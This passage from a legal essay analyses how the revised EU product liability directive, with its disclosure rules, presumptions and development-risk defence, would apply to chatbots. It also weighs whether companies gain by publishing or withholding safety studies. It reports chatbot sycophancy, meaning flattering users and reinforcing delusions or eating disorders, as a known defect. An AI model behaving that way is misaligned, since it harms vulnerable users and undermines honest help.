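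Burton had heard roughly twenty days of evidence on what the authority might have done differently, and thought this was in effect a negligence trial. In the full judgment, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, he allowed courts to compare a product with others on the market, but not to ask whether its maker could have done what the other makers did. On that approach, a claimant could use a rival's safer chatbot to show what people may expect, without proving that the defendant could have built one.

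Other lawyers have read the directive differently. Professor Jane Stapleton wrote in 1994 that, despite its language about strict liability, it rarely required more of manufacturers than negligence law did. The infected bags also differed from the product that the authority meant to supply, whereas a chatbot's sycophancy is present in every copy. Burton accepted that a fault shared by every unit would be harder to judge. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another English judge held that avoidability could sometimes be relevant. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a 2009 case about airbags, asked whether a safer design had been possible when the manufacturer sold the car, so the papers on consistency training could help a claimant there.

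Article 7 also provides that a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product" exists. The 1985 directive mentioned only better products that came later, while the new one also covers updates and better products already on sale. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores would not by themselves make an earlier model defective, nor would a competitor's filter. A judge can still consider such evidence alongside the chat logs and the claimant's medical records, whereas the American rule on later safety improvements sometimes excludes it.

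### Access to the company's research

Most European claimants have had much less access to a company's files than Americans get through discovery. Article 9 narrows the difference. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document or attends a hearing.

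Someone harmed by a chatbot might use the chat logs to make the claim plausible, then ask for the company's tests of that version. The company may have to compile its results into a form the court can understand. But the recitals refer to compiling "available evidence", so a claimant probably couldn't make the company retrain the model to see whether a published fix would have worked. The directive also doesn't give access to a rival's files, which remain a matter for national law. Lawyers' advice on sensitive research may be easier to obtain than in America, because in many EU countries communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged, as Reed Smith points out.

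If the company fails to disclose what the court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company therefore gains less by hiding a damaging study, at least from a claimant who knows enough to ask for it. It can try to rebut the presumption, but only without the evidence it refused to produce.

Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it provides for presumptions of the defect and the causal link. The court must presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from that defect. A claimant with delusions, for example, could cite published studies of other users to show what sycophantic chatbots typically do. A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows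 that they are likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works inside. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this presumption easier to obtain, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits it.

How a court describes the defect may matter as much as these presumptions. In the blood case, the claimants said the defect was the infection. The authority said that if it was at fault for not testing sooner, the defect was the lack of screening. Infected blood clearly caused the hepatitis, but a claimant who relied on the lack of screening would need to show that a test would have detected the infection in that particular bag. The same choice arises for a chatbot that encourages a delusion. If the defect is the encouragement, the claimant must link it to the illness, but if it is the absence of anti-sycophancy training, the claimant must show that the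 training would have changed those particular replies.

### When knowledge is accessible

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can still avoid liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. The leading decision on what counts as knowledge is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

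Britain had implemented the 1985 directive with a statute that made liability depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, since a company could win by showing that it had followed the normal precautions of its industry. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would read the statute that way. But it agreed that the test was objective and based on the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of the industry's habits or what the particular company knew. The court added that this knowledge must have been accessible when the company released the product.

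The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had explained accessibility by comparing two similar studies, one published by an American university researcher in an international English-language journal and the other by a researcher in Manchuria in a Chinese-language journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Manchurian study. He also thought that one scientist's opinion could make a danger foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagreed. The court did not expressly adopt either view and left the difficult cases to national judges.

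A safety paper on a public server is very unlikely to count as inaccessible, since anyone can find it within seconds and translate it if necessary. A 2019 article on Mondaq argued that manufacturers could no longer realistically claim they couldn't access research, and that their difficulty was now the amount of literature, much of it unreliable. This is a fair complaint about AI research, where many papers appear before peer review. But if one isolated opinion is enough to count as available knowledge, a company can't safely ignore a paper just because it lacks peer review. It might do better to show that the paper's methods were too poor to reveal anything.

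The new directive also extends the period covered by the test of available knowledge. Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot in January 2027, university researchers report in June that it makes eating disorders worse, and a user falls ill in September. Under the 1985 directive, the company could have argued that nobody could have known in January. Under the new one, a product remains within its maker's control for as long as the maker can update it. The recitals apply the test to that whole period, so the June paper would probably defeat the defence.

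Finland plans to keep excluding this defence, and Hungary limits it for certain medicines, according to Reed Smith. Any member state may introduce a new exclusion for a particular category of products, which could include chatbots, if it can justify the exclusion as proportionate and in the public interest.

### A danger without a remedy

The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone knew how to remove it. The blood authority argued that the defence applied because, before the test existed, nobody could tell which bags carried the virus. Burton rejected this because once producers know, or should know, that a product carries a risk, they supply it at their own risk, even if they cannot prevent the harm.

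An Amsterdam court had reached a different result two years earlier. A patient named Scholten had received HIV-infected blood from a donor infected so recently that no test could detect the virus. The court found the blood defective, because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but still allowed the supplier the defence. This is hard to reconcile with Burton's ruling, since the supplier knew of the risk and had estimated it at one in a million. Burton's reading seems closer to the directive's purpose, which is to compensate people whether or not the producer did its best.

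If European courts follow Burton, papers that report a danger without offering a fix become much more useful to claimants. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that training on human feedback did not eliminate sycophancy. In an American case, that finding is evidence of a known problem with no proven alternative design. In Europe, a company would then find it very difficult to claim that nobody could have discovered sycophancy in chatbots. The company could still argue that repeating a user's political opinions is a different defect from encouraging mania, and the outcome may depend on how broadly the court defines the problem.

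Publishing a system card could put a company in much the same position as the blood authority. The authority could not plead ignorance of hepatitis C, because doctors knew about it, and could not say that the public had accepted the risk, because patients did not know. Since researchers read system cards but most users don't, a card that describes a danger can end the development-risk defence without lowering the level of safety that users are entitled to expect. Telling users directly would give the company only limited protection, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

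### Whether silence preserves the defence

The test covers everyone's knowledge, not just the defendant's, so one company's paper can weaken the defence of every rival whose product has the same fault. The June study of eating disorders came from a university, but it would have had the same effect if a competitor had published it. A rival could reply that its chatbot works differently, which would be more convincing if the paper concerned a quirk of one model than if it described a common training method.

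Burton suggested that the modern equivalent of Manchuria might be unpublished research "retained within the laboratory or research department of a particular company", but he did not have to decide the point. On that reading, companies are not responsible for knowing what is in a competitor's files. The position of the company that did the research is less clear. Under the recitals, courts are to look to accessible knowledge and "not to the actual knowledge" of the defendant, so the company might argue that its own secret study doesn't count.

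That would be a strange use of words intended to stop companies from pleading ignorance. Burton's rule about known risks also seems to include a risk that only the producer knows about. And the study itself may be evidence that discovery was possible:

| Research | Defence of the company that did it | Defence of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper on a danger | Very weak from the date of publication | Equally weak if their products share the fault |
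| Secret study using published methods | Very weak, because the study shows that the methods worked | Weak, but claimants may never learn of the study |
| Secret study that needed private data | Uncertain, and weak if the court follows Burton on known risks | Probably intact |
| No study | Depends on what published methods could have revealed | The same |

Most dangerous chatbot behaviour probably belongs in the second or fourth row, because outsiders can find it by holding long conversations with the model and grading the replies. A company that avoided such tests would have to persuade a court that they could not have revealed the problem. Outsiders cannot find dangers that appear only across millions of private conversations. If only the developer can see that a certain kind of user tends to deteriorate after several months, it may well preserve its rivals' defence by staying silent, and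 it may hope to preserve its own.

Even then, keeping the study secret protects the company only against claims under the directive. Injured people can still sue for negligence under national law, where the secret study would be some of their best evidence. A company has more to gain from publishing once it has fixed the problem, because its current product no longer has the fault and its rivals can no longer say that nobody could have known. Until then, it still has the usual reasons not to publish.
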